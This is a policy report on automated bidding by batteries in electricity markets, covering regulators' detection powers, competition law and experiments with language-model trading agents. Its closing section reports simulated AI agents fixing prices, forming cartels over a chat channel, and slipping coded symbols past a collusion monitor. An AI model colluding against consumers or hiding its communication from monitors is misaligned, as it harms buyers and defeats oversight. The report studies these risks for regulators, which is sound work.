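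The batteries' results varied widely, which gives little support to the idea that they all behaved the same way. Such behaviour is also least likely in South Australia, since Eschenbaum traced nine of the region's batteries to seven software providers. However, even batteries running identical software would have earned different amounts if one was full and another almost empty. The event is best classed as unexplained, though an individual bidding error is one plausible reason for the losses at Templers.

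### Selling the same energy twice in Britain

Some British batteries repeatedly earn money from energy they never deliver, a practice called repetitive re-trading. Critchley (2026) attributes this to bottlenecks in the transmission network and to how the system operator pays to manage them.

Suppose a battery sits behind a transmission line that is already full. Its owner sells 50 MWh on the wholesale market at £80 per MWh and receives £4,000. The line cannot carry the power, so the operator accepts the owner's offer to cancel the delivery and buy the energy back at £50 per MWh. The owner pays £2,500, keeps £1,500, and still has the 50 MWh in the battery. To replace the cancelled delivery, the operator buys 50 MWh from a plant on the other side of the bottleneck at £100 per MWh. The operator pays the plant £5,000 but receives only £2,500 from the battery's owner, so the cancelled sale costs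 consumers £2,500. If the line is still full later, the owner can sell the same energy again.

British rules limit the profit from such arrangements to roughly what the owner would have made without the bottleneck. Each round may look reasonable by that standard, but without the bottleneck the battery would have delivered its energy after the first sale and had nothing left to sell in the second round.

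The bidders are responding to a flaw in the payment rules, not malfunctioning or responding to one another. Critchley notes that for many years the practice mainly involved pumped hydro and other plants that can store energy for long periods. It became a problem with batteries once enough of them had joined the grid. The practice therefore does not require automated bidding, although an optimiser that counts the payments as ordinary revenue could repeat the trade without anyone having planned it.

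### What the Australian operator has warned about

AEMO publishes an annual review of threats to the power system. The June 2025 draft of its *2025 General Power System Risk Review Report* says that autobidders make bidding more efficient and responsive but also create risks, particularly if a few providers dominate.

Part of AEMO's concern is that a concentration of providers could distort prices, because it undermines the market design's assumption that many participants compete. Eschenbaum's study, published later, offers some evidence for this.

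The other warnings concern times when AEMO has to override the market. Large spinning generators help keep the grid's voltage stable, so if one of them plans to shut down, AEMO may order it to stay on. According to AEMO, this can set off continuing rebids, which autobidders may make rapid and potentially destabilising. For example, the first generator's extra output could lower the price, and software could respond by withdrawing a second generator from the market. AEMO would then have to order that one to stay on too. Autobidders typically rebid less than an hour before dispatch, which would leave the control room little time to plan. AEMO suggests a possible reform that would let it reject rebids during an intervention.

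AEMO cites no instance of this happening. It lists autobidding as an emerging risk, not as one of the four priority risks it analyses in detail. AEMO's *2025 GPSRR Final Consultation Report* (2025) lists the significant differences between the draft and final review, and none concerns autobidding.

The same draft separately warns about how quickly batteries can change their output, mainly when their control equipment is faulty. A large battery might swing between its maximum and minimum output within a fraction of one alternating-current cycle, which lasts a fiftieth of a second. Protective equipment could mistake these swings for a fault and disconnect transmission lines, which might lead to further outages. AEMO does not expect such malfunctions to be common. Tesla opposed additional controls on how fast batteries change their output, but AEMO replied that such controls were still worth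 considering.

AEMO's modelling also shows that many batteries responding together can help. In one simulation, the grid suddenly lost 2 GW of generation in Victoria. With batteries only in South Australia, their response pushed a large flow of power through the interconnector between the two states. The flow was smaller and the frequency fell less when every region had batteries. These batteries respond to frequency, usually within about a second, rather than waiting for the next five-minute price, so the delay that can make a price loop unstable is much shorter.

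The 2026 review has no separate section on autobidding. AEMO now gives more prominence to other risks, including data centres and voltage control, though that does not mean it considers the autobidding problem solved. The closest warning concerns aggregators, companies that control many small batteries as if they were one power plant.

AEMO has observed some aggregators changing their output in sudden steps at the start of a trading interval, because their algorithms are maximising revenue, rather than moving gradually from one target to the next as large power stations do. At certain prices, an aggregator's batteries may switch from charging at full power to discharging at full power. AEMO says this has no material effect on the grid's frequency at a small scale, but could become a risk as more batteries come under common control. Few rules limit how quickly aggregators respond to prices.

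This is the closest real counterpart to the simulated household batteries that synchronized. The sudden steps have been observed, but the harm is still only forecast. The feedback loop between price and demand could become unstable only if there were enough batteries to move the price themselves.

Data centres could cause similar problems without trading. Many are likely to use similar settings to protect their computers, and typical equipment disconnects if the voltage falls below 70% of normal for more than 20 milliseconds. Faults on transmission lines typically last 80 to 220 milliseconds. AEMO calculates that by 2030 a single fault near Sydney could disconnect about 1,500 MW of data centres at once if new ones do not have to meet a stricter standard. The mismatch in August 2025 was about as large and also came from many machines following the same rule.

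AEMO counted 21 significant operating incidents in the year to June 2026. The ones it highlights as relevant to larger failures are the August 2025 forecasting error, three occasions when a pair of coal units failed together, and a loss of control-room data that led to the suspension of the New South Wales market. It attributes none of them to bidding. It also discusses the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, which followed an uncontrolled rise in voltage. But these reviews cover threats to the physical grid. A bidding error like Kwinana's can cost millions of dollars without affecting the frequency or cutting off any customers, so it would be unlikely to appear in a list of operating incidents.

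## What regulators can detect and what the rules require

When software pushes a price too high, it doesn't disturb the grid's frequency, so regulators have to find the problem in the bids. In Australia this is mainly the AER's job. For every rebid, the AER can see the prices, the quantities, the time and a short reason with a category code, such as P for a change at the plant or A for a change in AEMO's forecasts. It does not routinely see the software's objective, code or training data.

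Owners have to keep records of why they made each bid, and Fluence points out that the AER can demand an explanation and take action if the answer is poor. But the quality of the explanation depends on what the software recorded. The Australian Financial Markets Association (AFMA) is an industry body whose members include major NEM traders. Its response to the AER, *Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026), reports that a number of its members find the reasons from some autobidders inadequate for judging what a bid was for.

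Even a full explanation may not reveal a breach. The rules forbid false or misleading bids, but an owner who moves a battery's capacity to $15,000 and intends to honour that bid has misled nobody. The Justice and Equity Centre (2026), a law and policy organisation, argues in *Updates to the AER's Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* that no regulator can currently tell a legitimate rebid from an illegitimate one. It says this is partly because the system examines bids one at a time. If a battery stays idle so that its owner's coal plant can earn more, its bid may look reasonable on its own. The AER compares portfolio batteries with standalone ones in its market reports, but the Centre wants new powers to police bids in the context of the owner's portfolio.

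### Ways to look for collusion

A statistical screen searches the bids for patterns that collusion would produce, such as several rivals moving megawatts out of their low price bands at once. It needs no cooperation from the bidders, but it produces false alarms. The NEM received about 12 million energy bids in 2025, so a screen that flagged one innocent bid in a thousand would produce about 12,000 false alarms a year. It would also miss some real coordination, because sellers who take turns setting a high price can each be making their most profitable offer. The AEMC staff paper *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion* adds that the more sophisticated methods work only after the event and need a lot of data.

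Eschenbaum's study of shared software is a screen of this more sophisticated kind. It used public bids and an open-source copy of the dispatch program, which suggests that a well-staffed regulator could do the same. But a modest unrecorded cost would explain Fluence's bids as well as the pursuit of joint profit would, so the evidence is enough to open an investigation but probably too little to win a court case.

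A regulator could instead inspect a program's inputs and object if they included information such as rivals' private plans. AEMC staff cite a 2021 paper by Courthoud as showing that the inputs may not reveal whether an algorithm can learn to collude. Abada and Lambin's simulations support this, since their batteries reached high prices using only past market prices. A shared price forecast is just as ambiguous, because it would appear among the inputs whether or not the software also protected the provider's other customers.

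An inspector who read the code would learn more about the products that Tesla and Fluence describe than about the programs in most simulations. The developers of an optimiser write down what it should maximise, so the inspector could check whether that is the profit of one battery or the combined profit of twenty. In a learning program, the code may contain only an instruction to maximise the owner's profit, as in Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's market, and the strategy is in the trained network, where it is hard to read.

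Fluence says that Mosaic keeps the bidding for different owners' batteries separate, so the software bidding for one owner's battery has no information about the others. An inspector could verify this, but would also have to read the settings that vary between batteries, which include a "price elasticity assumption". This presumably describes how far the price moves when a battery sells more, and a wrong value across a whole fleet could make every battery withhold too much power.

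Another proposal is to retrain a program from scratch and see whether it returns to the same prices. AEMC staff consider this impractical because training is slow and expensive, and they quote Courthoud's own view that authorities cannot ask firms to reset their algorithms just to check for collusion. The test could also give the wrong answer if one program is retrained while its rivals stay unchanged. If the retrained program finds a more profitable strategy, the test could flag it as collusive, even though its earlier high price may have come from poor learning, which is how Lopes de Moraes and De Losso explain the prices in Calvano's market. If the rivals punish undercutting, the retrained program may learn that the high price is its best choice and return to it, so the test could miss real collusion.

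Some methods avoid a reset by using a learning program's own experiments. When the program tries an unusual bid, an observer can see how its rivals respond. This works only while the program is still experimenting, so it would be no use with an optimiser such as Mosaic.

The remaining option is to examine logs that record what data the software had, which rule or calculation it applied and what it submitted. Such logs should make a fault like the one in Synergy's Kwinana software easy to trace. They are less useful against tacit collusion, because each owner's log may accurately show that a high offer was the most profitable one available. For shared software, a regulator could also rerun one owner's logged decisions without the other customers' data. If the bids changed, the software was using other customers' information to bid for that owner.

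Logs also can't provide evidence of supervision if no trader was on shift. Fluence said that traders are always on shift, but AEMC staff had heard anecdotally that companies using autobidders sometimes have none overnight, which the staff consider a breach of the rules. Nobody has published figures that would settle this, although companies' shift rosters would be much easier to audit than neural networks.

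### The rule-maker's trilemma

AEMC staff say policymakers face a trilemma. Waiting until collusion occurs is unacceptable. Detecting it may be prohibitively expensive, if it is possible at all. Banning the tools would forfeit benefits such as faster, cheaper decisions and easier entry for new companies.

The objection to banning automated bidding is strong, because owners can hardly run a large battery without it. Small household batteries would be even harder to manage by hand.

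The claim about detection is less convincing because AEMC staff wrote it before Eschenbaum's study, which suggests that finding suspicious behaviour takes modest resources. Proving what caused the behaviour takes far more. AEMC staff also worry that companies will stop improving their software if a regulator might punish them for an outcome they didn't foresee. That is a reason to be careful with penalties, but it has little bearing on whether to collect information.

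Australian authorities have so far mostly waited, although AEMC staff reject that option. *AEMC releases July 2024 working paper 'Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion'* (McArdle, 2025) points out that the AEMC did not publish the staff's July 2024 paper until September 2025. An expert panel led by Tim Nelson then recommended that the market bodies and the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) work together on rule changes, and energy ministers asked the AEMC to lead. AEMC's *High level work program 2026-27* (2026) schedules a review of algorithmic bidding from June 2026 to June 2027, so any resulting rule will arrive about three years after the staff's warning.

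If Eschenbaum's estimate of $5.5 million a year is roughly right, waiting has probably cost little so far, but the cost could rise quickly as the battery fleet grows.

The trilemma can be avoided by making high prices harder to sustain, which AEMC staff consider the most effective approach. Cheaper entry, fewer transmission bottlenecks and customers who respond to prices all do this, whether or not anyone can detect collusion. Shared software weakens this remedy somewhat, because a new owner adds less competition if it hands its bidding to the company that already bids for its rivals.

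### The case for publishing less

AEMC staff also want AEMO to publish only the minimum data needed for efficient bidding. Public data normally help customers find a better deal, but most electricity customers never see the wholesale price, so competitors are the main readers of detailed bid data in the NEM.

The staff's main example is petrol in Perth, where a government scheme published every station's prices a day ahead. Byrne and de Roos found in 2019 that BP used price increases to lead its rivals to a new pattern of higher prices, and that tacit collusion raised margins by up to 57% between 2010 and 2015. Publishing the prices made this easier because every retailer could see whether the others had followed.

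For the NEM, AEMC staff suggest delaying the release of past bids, or publishing only the network limits currently restricting the market. The second change would make it harder to work out rivals' dispatch targets. The staff also advise against revealing how much energy competitors can store or generate. AEMO's disclosure reform of July 2025 did almost the opposite, two months before the staff's advice became public.

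Delaying the publication of bids might achieve less than the staff hope. In the earlier model of tacit collusion, even ten equal sellers can sustain a high price if a dollar in the next round is worth at least 90 cents today. If AEMO held back all bids for 90 days, and rivals needed that long to notice undercutting, the sellers could still keep the price up, because at a discount rate of 10% a year a dollar in 90 days is worth about 97.7 cents today. Rivals would probably notice sooner, because AEMO would still publish the price every five minutes. Delayed publication didn't stop the generators in Campania, who appear to have coordinated through bids that were two weeks old.

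A delay could still make it harder for sellers to reach a high price in the first place. Learning programs need feedback, and the Alberta generators' alleged signals worked because rivals saw them within hours. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for bids from the last few hours, which the NEM already keeps private until the next trading day.

Publishing less would also make it harder to schedule plants efficiently. A battery's owner might have to decide at 3 pm whether to sell at 6 pm or 7 pm. If the owner doesn't know that the region's other batteries are nearly empty, it may sell too early, and a more expensive plant will have to run later. AEMO would still see every bid and could keep the grid balanced, but the bids would be based on worse forecasts. Hiding network limits would create a similar problem for a battery behind a line that is about to reach its capacity.

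Modo Energy argues for more visibility. It expects prices to form better and be easier to forecast if small batteries and large flexible customers joined the auction or became visible to it. Secrecy could also favour the biggest software providers, which can see how much energy all their customers' batteries hold. In Eschenbaum's data, bidders missed fewer profits after the disclosure reform but reacted more sharply to scarcity.

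Publishing bids a few months late would inconvenience researchers, but keeping them secret permanently would do far more harm. Without public bids, nobody outside the market bodies could have tested whether shared software raises prices.

### The proposal to label automated bids

In March 2026, the AER opened a review of its guideline on rebidding and asked for views on several new requirements. One would require an autobidder to label each rebid by adding "AB" to its category code, so a rebid prompted by a change at the plant would carry the code P-AB instead of P. The AER also raised the possibility of requiring owners to certify and test every bidding model, recertify it after a material change, and be able to suspend it at any time.

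SEC Energy supported the label, calling the idea "simple and effective" and saying it would help people see whether a pattern of rebids came from an algorithm or a trader. The renewable energy company Iberdrola did not object in *AER consults on Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026), but asked the AER to clarify whether the label would apply when a trader sends a bid through an autobidder's interface.

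Fluence opposed the label for nearly the same reason. Most battery rebids involve both a trader and software, because the trader often changes a setting and the software then writes and submits the rebid. Fluence expects that many companies would label every rebid "AB", and says the AER can already find the information in owners' records.

The Justice and Equity Centre doubted that the label would help consumers. The label might show afterwards how much software had contributed to a problem, but it wouldn't make collusion less likely, and the AER would still have to process all the bids. The Centre also considered the wider duties too vague to enforce. It warned that weak rules could give the impression of regulation where little exists.

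The critics have the stronger argument. Software already submits most rebids by batteries and renewable plants, so marking one of them "AB" would reveal very little. A code for the provider and software version would be much more useful, and would have made Eschenbaum's uncertain manual matching unnecessary. It would also let the regulator check whether many batteries changed their behaviour on the day of an update.

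Some of the other suggestions would have reduced the information available. SEC Energy proposed a standard reason, such as "Autobidder Optimisation", for rebids that software adjusts continuously. This would save work, but the AER would learn nothing about any particular bid from thousands of identical reasons. Iberdrola suggested limiting each unit to two rebids per five-minute interval and blocking rebids that change nothing. The block seems harmless, but Fluence objects to a limit because an owner may need another rebid to correct a mistake.

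None of these proposals has taken effect. The AER was legally required to review the guideline by 30 September 2026 because of a separate reform that lets groups of small batteries and flexible customers take part in the auction. In April, AEMO proposed to pause that reform and reset its timetable. The AER then postponed further revisions and said it would reopen the consultation once the reform was settled, taking the existing submissions into account. The last substantive revision was in 2019, to prepare the guideline for five-minute settlement.

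### The August 2026 bulletin

The AER issued a compliance bulletin on automated bidding on 5 August 2026. It states that owners remain responsible for every bid, whether it comes from a trader, their own software or an outside provider. It expects owners to vet a provider before signing a contract, check its work regularly and have a plan for when the service fails.

The bulletin also says that a provider may be liable for an owner's breach if it was directly or indirectly involved. AFMA had opposed this idea when the AER raised it in March. It said such provisions normally catch "getaway drivers, not car manufacturers", and that financial regulators don't hold software suppliers liable for their customers' trades. It also argued that the threat of liability could drive useful products out of Australia.

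The comparison suits a company that sells a tool and leaves customers to use it, but it is less apt for a provider whose software calculates a battery's bids every five minutes, especially if the provider takes a share of the revenue. AFMA's narrower legal point is harder to dismiss. On AFMA's reading, such provisions first require a proven breach by the owner, so the provider cannot be involved in a breach if holding a battery back breaks no rule.

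The AER expects bids made through a shared software provider to be independent, reflecting each owner's own technical limits, portfolio and commercial intentions, and it reminds companies of the penalties for cartels. Software that sacrificed one owner's profit to help the provider's other customers would clearly fall short of that expectation. The AER does not explain whether using a common price forecast would also fall short.

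Iberdrola had asked for something more concrete, namely that providers show evidence of "ring-fencing" (barriers that keep competing customers' bids and information apart). Barriers inside the software would not help in another case the company raised, an outage in which one person at the provider might have to bid manually for a whole fleet of competing batteries.

The AER will accept automatic logs as records if they capture the inputs, decision logic and output of each bidding decision. It suggests that owners also record what triggered a rebid, the relevant thresholds and any standing instructions to the provider. This is probably the most useful part of the bulletin, because investigators need these details. But the bulletin has no legal force, and its suggestions about records will become binding only if the AER puts them in the guideline.

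### How Europe and the United States differ

The European Union made some comparable expectations compulsory in 2024, when it revised REMIT, its rules against energy market abuse. The new *Article 5a Algorithmic trading* (2024) requires companies that trade by algorithm to have effective controls, trading limits and enough system capacity, and to prevent erroneous orders. They must also tell their national regulator and ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, that they trade this way.

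This avoids part of the Australian argument about labels, because a company reports that it trades by algorithm and does not have to label each order. In ACER's interpretation, trading is algorithmic if a program can set an order's details with little or no human involvement. A company would therefore not obviously be exempt just because a trader chose the program's settings that morning.

ACER also gained powers to investigate cross-border abuse, according to Business Review's *REMIT II in the light of increasing investigations on market manipulation*. These rules are well suited to deliberate manipulation and faulty software, and mandatory controls should catch a bug like Synergy's. The rules do much less about tacit collusion, since a well-tested program with sensible limits can still learn that undercutting is unprofitable.

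Before setting the price, market operators in the United States test sellers for market power. If a seller fails and its offer is higher than the estimated cost of its plant's power, the operator's system automatically lowers the offer to that estimate. When a transmission line is full, PJM, the largest American market, checks whether it could relieve the bottleneck without the seller and the two largest other suppliers. New York's operator checks whether an offer is too far above the estimate and whether it would raise the price too much.

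In the earlier three-plant market, the second plant had a cost of $50 and its owner could ask $119. If the operator allowed a margin of $25 on both the offer and its effect on the price, the $119 offer would exceed both limits. The operator would replace it with $50, and the price would stay at $50. Nobody would have to find out whether the owner had colluded, used its own market power or installed faulty software. PJM's test allows for the possibility that a few sellers are acting together, but it counts owners, so it would treat three companies with the same autobidder as three separate sellers.

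Such caps are hard to set for batteries because the operator has to estimate the value of keeping their energy for later. Suppose a stored megawatt-hour is worth $240 and the operator caps its offer at $150. The battery may then sell in the late afternoon and have nothing left when the price reaches $400. California's operator includes an estimate of this opportunity cost in its figure for batteries, but Qin and colleagues prove that an honest battery can make very high offers, so the estimate could easily be too low.

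The NEM has a price cap for the whole market but no automatic caps on individual offers below that level. Adding them would be a large change because investors in the NEM rely on occasional high prices to recover their costs, whereas several American markets also pay plants for being available. The caps would have to let prices rise when electricity is genuinely scarce.

### Why competition law may not reach the software

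Australia's ban on cartels applies to companies that reach a contract, an arrangement or an understanding. The agreement need not be written, but it requires some meeting of minds. Two owners who have not communicated could separately buy learning programs, and both programs could learn to make high offers because these are more profitable. The owners may not know why their profits rose. Raising prices in response to a rival is generally legal when people do it, so a prosecutor would struggle to identify what the owners had agreed to.

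The law also prohibits "concerted practices", which fall short of an agreement but still seem to require some cooperation between the companies. It prohibits the misuse of market power too, but that rule applies to firms with substantial market power, which the owner of a single battery rarely has. AEMC staff summarise *Algorithmic Collusion and Australian Competition Law* (Chan 2021), which argues that the law does not prohibit algorithmic collusion in the NEM. Australian courts have not yet tested the question.

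A prosecutor has more evidence when owners share bidding software, because each has signed a contract with the same provider. If the provider had promised to coordinate its customers' bids, the case would closely resemble an ordinary cartel with an intermediary. The case would be far weaker if the coordination came from a badly chosen setting that nobody had noticed. The bids could look identical in both cases, which is another reason the logs and code matter.

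Chan proposes requiring generators to notify the ACCC when they adopt or change AI for bidding. Chan would also extend the ban on concerted practices to cases where economic analysis shows coordination and the company was aware of it but took no reasonable steps to stop it. AEMC staff object to the notification proposal because it is hard to define a change worth reporting. A program that retrains every night changes constantly, and its owner may not understand how.

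The second proposal is more promising because it doesn't depend on finding an agreement, but it would rely heavily on economic analysis, and joint profit leaves most of the missed profit in Eschenbaum's data unexplained. Awareness may be easier to establish than it first appears, because an owner can no longer claim ignorance once a regulator has shown it that its battery regularly gives up profit to the benefit of its provider's other customers.

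The federal government has been considering a different reform. *Strengthening the PEMM provisions in the Competition and Consumer Act 2010*, a consultation by the federal energy department (DCCEEW) that closed in January 2026, raised the possibility of banning the manipulation of one electricity-related market to profit in another. Such a ban could cover a battery owner that withholds capacity to raise the value of its financial contracts. It would not obviously apply to two programs that keep the price high in a single market without communicating.

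## What language-model agents do when they trade with one another

The bidding programs described so far either optimise a formula or learn by trial and error. A language-model agent instead works from written instructions, using a large language model such as GPT-4 that has been trained on an enormous amount of text and then tuned to do what users ask. In each round of a market, ordinary software sends the model its instructions, recent prices and profits, and usually some notes the model wrote in the previous round. The model replies with some text and a price, and the software submits the price.

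A language-model agent receives its goal as a written instruction, such as to maximise long-run profit, rather than as code like an optimiser. The model decides how to pursue that goal, and its training text includes textbook accounts of price wars and cartels. The agent can also write to its competitors if someone gives it a channel. It doesn't need long training in the market. Language-model agents have reached high prices within 300 rounds, which would take 25 hours in the NEM, whereas Calvano's Q-learners needed the equivalent of about eight years to settle.

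The evidence so far comes from simulations. Delta Air Lines uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares, but such uses are too recent to have produced public data on a useful scale (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*).

### Two GPT-4 sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer began this line of research in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), where they put two GPT-4 agents in Calvano's market. Each agent saw both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds and its own sales and profits, but not the formula for demand. The agents could not exchange messages, and their instructions did not mention that the competitor was a program.

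The researchers tried two sets of instructions, running each 21 times for 300 rounds. In one, they warned the sellers against actions that "undermine profitability". In the other, they encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that a seller usually sells more by charging less than its competitor. With the hint about undercutting, prices averaged 1.69 at the end, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. With the profitability warning, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the sellers earned close to monopoly profits.

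The hint changed what the model emphasised without giving it new information. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with each set of instructions whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more, the agents answered yes every time. In a similar two-seller market, Neves and Bussmann (2026), in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, found that even writing the instructions in Portuguese instead of English affected the outcome.

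When one seller had the profitability warning and the other had the undercutting hint, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the seller with the hint earned more. A company choosing instructions for its agent would therefore have some reason to prefer the wording that leads to lower prices.

GPT-4 is now an old model, so Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the profitability warning. The average price was still high, at 1.79, but the sellers reached only about 43% on Calvano's profit scale, compared with 85% for the Q-learners.

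Wording mattered even more in an auction where two agents bid for the same item and the winner paid its own bid. Agents reminded that lower bids cost less kept an average of 11.5% of the item's value as profit, compared with 0.6% for agents reminded that higher bids win more often.

### Following an instruction or forming a strategy

An agent told to maximise profit might charge a high price because it predicts retaliation if it charges less. It might also associate profit with high prices. To test whether the prospect of a price war affects pricing, Fish and colleagues returned to early rounds of their experiment, replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the model choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, this raised the price by an average of 0.04. Sentences recommending undercutting lowered it by about the same amount.

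The notes therefore affect the price, but only slightly compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The agents also rarely wrote about price wars, which appear in 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans.

Fish and colleagues also found that, with the profitability warning, a seller's price fell by about 0.10 for each 1.00 that its competitor's price had fallen in the round before. The paper describes this as consistent with punishment, but the reaction looks too weak to deter price cuts. If both sellers charge 1.80 and one permanently cuts its price to 1.70, the measured rate implies that the other would eventually come down only to about 1.78. Under the demand formula, the seller that cut its price would then earn about 6% more than before. Agents may react more sharply to a large cut than this average suggests. The estimate also treats price cuts and price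 rises alike, so it can't be used to answer Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's objection that apparent punishment can follow a price rise too.

The best evidence that these agents take the future into account comes from Keppo and colleagues, who ran a smaller open model from the DeepSeek family in the same market ten times per condition. When the instructions gave future profit a discount factor of 0.95, two sellers settled at an average price of 1.80. When the factor was zero, so that only the current round mattered, they settled at the competitive price of 1.47. Because the model could find the competitive price when its instructions gave future profit no weight, failed exploration is a less likely explanation for its high prices than for those of Q-learners.

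A vaguer instruction, that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, had no such effect. When Fish and colleagues gave it to GPT-4 agents, the average price was still 1.69, and the agents mentioned price wars more often than they had without the instruction.

### When sellers can send messages

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five buyers and five sellers, all language-model agents, traded an unnamed metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller US$80 and was worth US$100 to a buyer, and each agent could trade one lot per round. In most versions of the experiment, each seller could send one message per round to the other sellers.

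Some sellers also received a message from their "CEO" warning that management was tracking the average price of their trades and would decommission them if their margins were poor. In other sessions, another model monitored the sellers' messages for collusion. If it gave them the worst score, they could send only five characters per message from then on. The table shows the results with GPT-4.1 sellers.

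| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' combined profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | US$87.71 | US$613 |
| Messages | US$90.52 | US$451 |
| Messages and monitoring | US$86.24 | US$365 |
| Messages and pressure from the CEO | US$96.26 | US$378 |
| Messages, monitoring and pressure | US$96.16 | US$450 |

When the sellers could message one another, their asking prices rose and became more alike, but their profits were lower. Five sellers that each sold one lot every round at US$90 would have made US$1,500 in total, so even the most successful group missed most of its possible profit. The buyers often held out for a better price. In Fish and colleagues' market, a formula sets how much customers purchase, so customers can't hold out, and high prices may look easier to sustain than they are.

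Monitoring reduced coordination, although some sellers responded to the character limit by sending symbols such as "~" and "↓", which could mean "hold" and "lower". Pressure from the CEO outweighed the monitoring. But the CEO's message rewards a high price on each trade, so even a seller acting alone would have reason to hold out for more. The high prices under pressure are therefore better evidence that the sellers obeyed the CEO than that they colluded.

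Agrawal and colleagues treat US$90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the sellers' cost and the buyers' value. But with five willing buyers and five willing sellers, any price from US$80 to US$100 would balance supply and demand. At US$96, sellers took most of the gains from trade, which they could have done without colluding.

The agents' messages can be much clearer evidence. The LessWrong post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes a simulated auction in which models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels without being told to. One seller proposed a common asking price to another and explained that "No undercutting ensures clearing at bidmax=63". The instructions described each agent as purely an execution algorithm with the goal of maximising profit, which may have discouraged the models from considering whether forming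 a cartel was legal.

A competition authority could use such a message far more easily than a pattern of similar bids. The NEM's auction has no chat channel, but bidders may be able to communicate through the offers themselves, as they allegedly did in Alberta.

### What the agents can see

The same model can compete or keep prices high depending on how its owner sets it up. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) uses a harsher market in which the seller with the lowest price gets every customer. Each unit costs 0.10 to supply, and customers will pay up to 0.36.

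Two agents based on Google's Gemini 3 Flash kept prices high when they saw every recent price, including their rival's, and chose a new price each round. In another version, the agents saw only a summary of their own results. Every 25 or 50 rounds, they assigned probabilities to 21 possible prices, and the software used those probabilities to draw prices until the next update. In this version, prices fell nearly to cost and customers received 95% of the total gains from trade, compared with 15% in the first.

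Bichler and colleagues changed the features separately in Calvano's market to find out which difference mattered, with five runs for each change. Prices stayed high when agents chose probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's price removed roughly half of the excess over the competitive price, and so did replacing the full history with a summary. Doing both lowered prices further.

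This gives some support to the AEMC staff's advice to publish less data, but hiding prices did not always restore competition. In one run of the harsher market, one agent could not see its rival's price, while the other saw everything. The better-informed agent kept returning to a high price, and the other learned from its own sales that it could charge one too. The market price averaged 0.26 near the end, still far above cost. The agent with less information earned 71% of the profit by usually charging a little less than its rival.

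Language-model agents can also profit by competing. The version that saw summaries earned 71–72% of the total profit over 2,000 rounds against four standard learning algorithms, mainly by undercutting them. An agent that keeps its price high can be undercut too. One fast-learning algorithm that could see its rival's prices kept its own just below such an agent's and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 rounds the agent gave up its high price, and both prices fell to about 0.19.

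### More sellers and different software

Most of these experiments have only two sellers. Keppo and colleagues tried up to five and concluded that adding sellers breaks up collusion, because with five the price was only 3% above the competitive level. However, they measured that 3% against the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers join, and recalculating it for five sellers from the paper's demand formula raises the percentage considerably.

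| Sellers | Average price | Reported excess | Competitive price for this many sellers | Recalculated excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

Having four or five sellers still helps, but five agents had not returned to competitive prices after 1,000 rounds. The price given for five sellers is the lowest among them at the end of each run, so the other four were charging at least as much.

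Other experiments give conflicting results on how the number of agents affects coordination. *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* studies repeated auctions in which language-model bidders decide when to accept an offer and cannot exchange messages. The bidders coordinated in small auctions and competed as their number grew. In Bichler and colleagues' harsher market, three agents that saw every price kept undercutting one another, while four such agents all charged the maximum from round 74 onwards, though the four-agent result comes from a single run.

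Differences between the sellers often lowered prices. In Keppo and colleagues' two-seller market, the excess fell from 22% to 10% when one agent cared only about the current round, and to 7% when only one could see its rival's past prices. The excess was between 2% and 8% when a language-model agent faced a Q-learner. But pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the larger one set a high price and the smaller one followed. Using different models may therefore do little to protect a market if they react to each other in similar ways.

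The length of an experiment may matter too. Keystone, a consultancy, ran GPT-4o and o3-mini eight times each, for 3,000 rounds per run, in a market with the same demand as Fish and colleagues'. The agents tested different prices and eventually lowered them to compete. Keystone calls its results small in scale, but its runs were ten times as long as Fish and colleagues'. Keppo and colleagues ended a run once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, so they would have missed any later fall in prices.

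### Agents that trade electricity

No published experiment appears to have put language-model bidders in a wholesale electricity auction. The closest is *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026), which simulates a local market where ten households with spare solar power sell to ten others in 100 daily auctions.

A buyer that fails to trade pays the utility 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a seller that fails to trade receives 10 cents. Each household's agent, based on GPT-5 mini, receives those two prices and its own recent bids and rewards, then submits a price with a brief explanation. The auction accepts the highest bids from buyers and the lowest offers from sellers. All trades use the same price, halfway between the lowest accepted bid and the highest accepted offer.

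The language-model agents traded successfully from the start, while a simple learning program needed about 40 rounds to do as well. When the researchers raised both utility prices by 7 cents, the language-model agents adjusted immediately. The learning program kept making bids suited to the old prices and did worse than random bidding. A battery owner would value this ability to adjust, since conditions in a real electricity market change constantly.

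When every household used a language model, the price rose from about 14 to 18 cents and was still rising at the end. Lotfi and colleagues attribute this to sellers learning to exploit the buyers' expensive alternative. But sellers had an equally poor alternative, so by the same reasoning one could expect buyers to push the price down. The paper compares the price with a Nash equilibrium of 15 cents, which is just the midpoint between the utility's prices of 10 and 20 cents. Because supply and demand were equal, any price in that range could balance the market. Everyone bidding 18 cents would also be a Nash equilibrium, since no household could gain by changing only its own bid.

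The increase therefore moved money from buyers to sellers, but it does not show that the sellers colluded. The researchers did not test whether sellers retaliated against lower offers, and the paper does not give the number of repeat runs. The simple learning program also ended above the midpoint, at about 16.5 cents.

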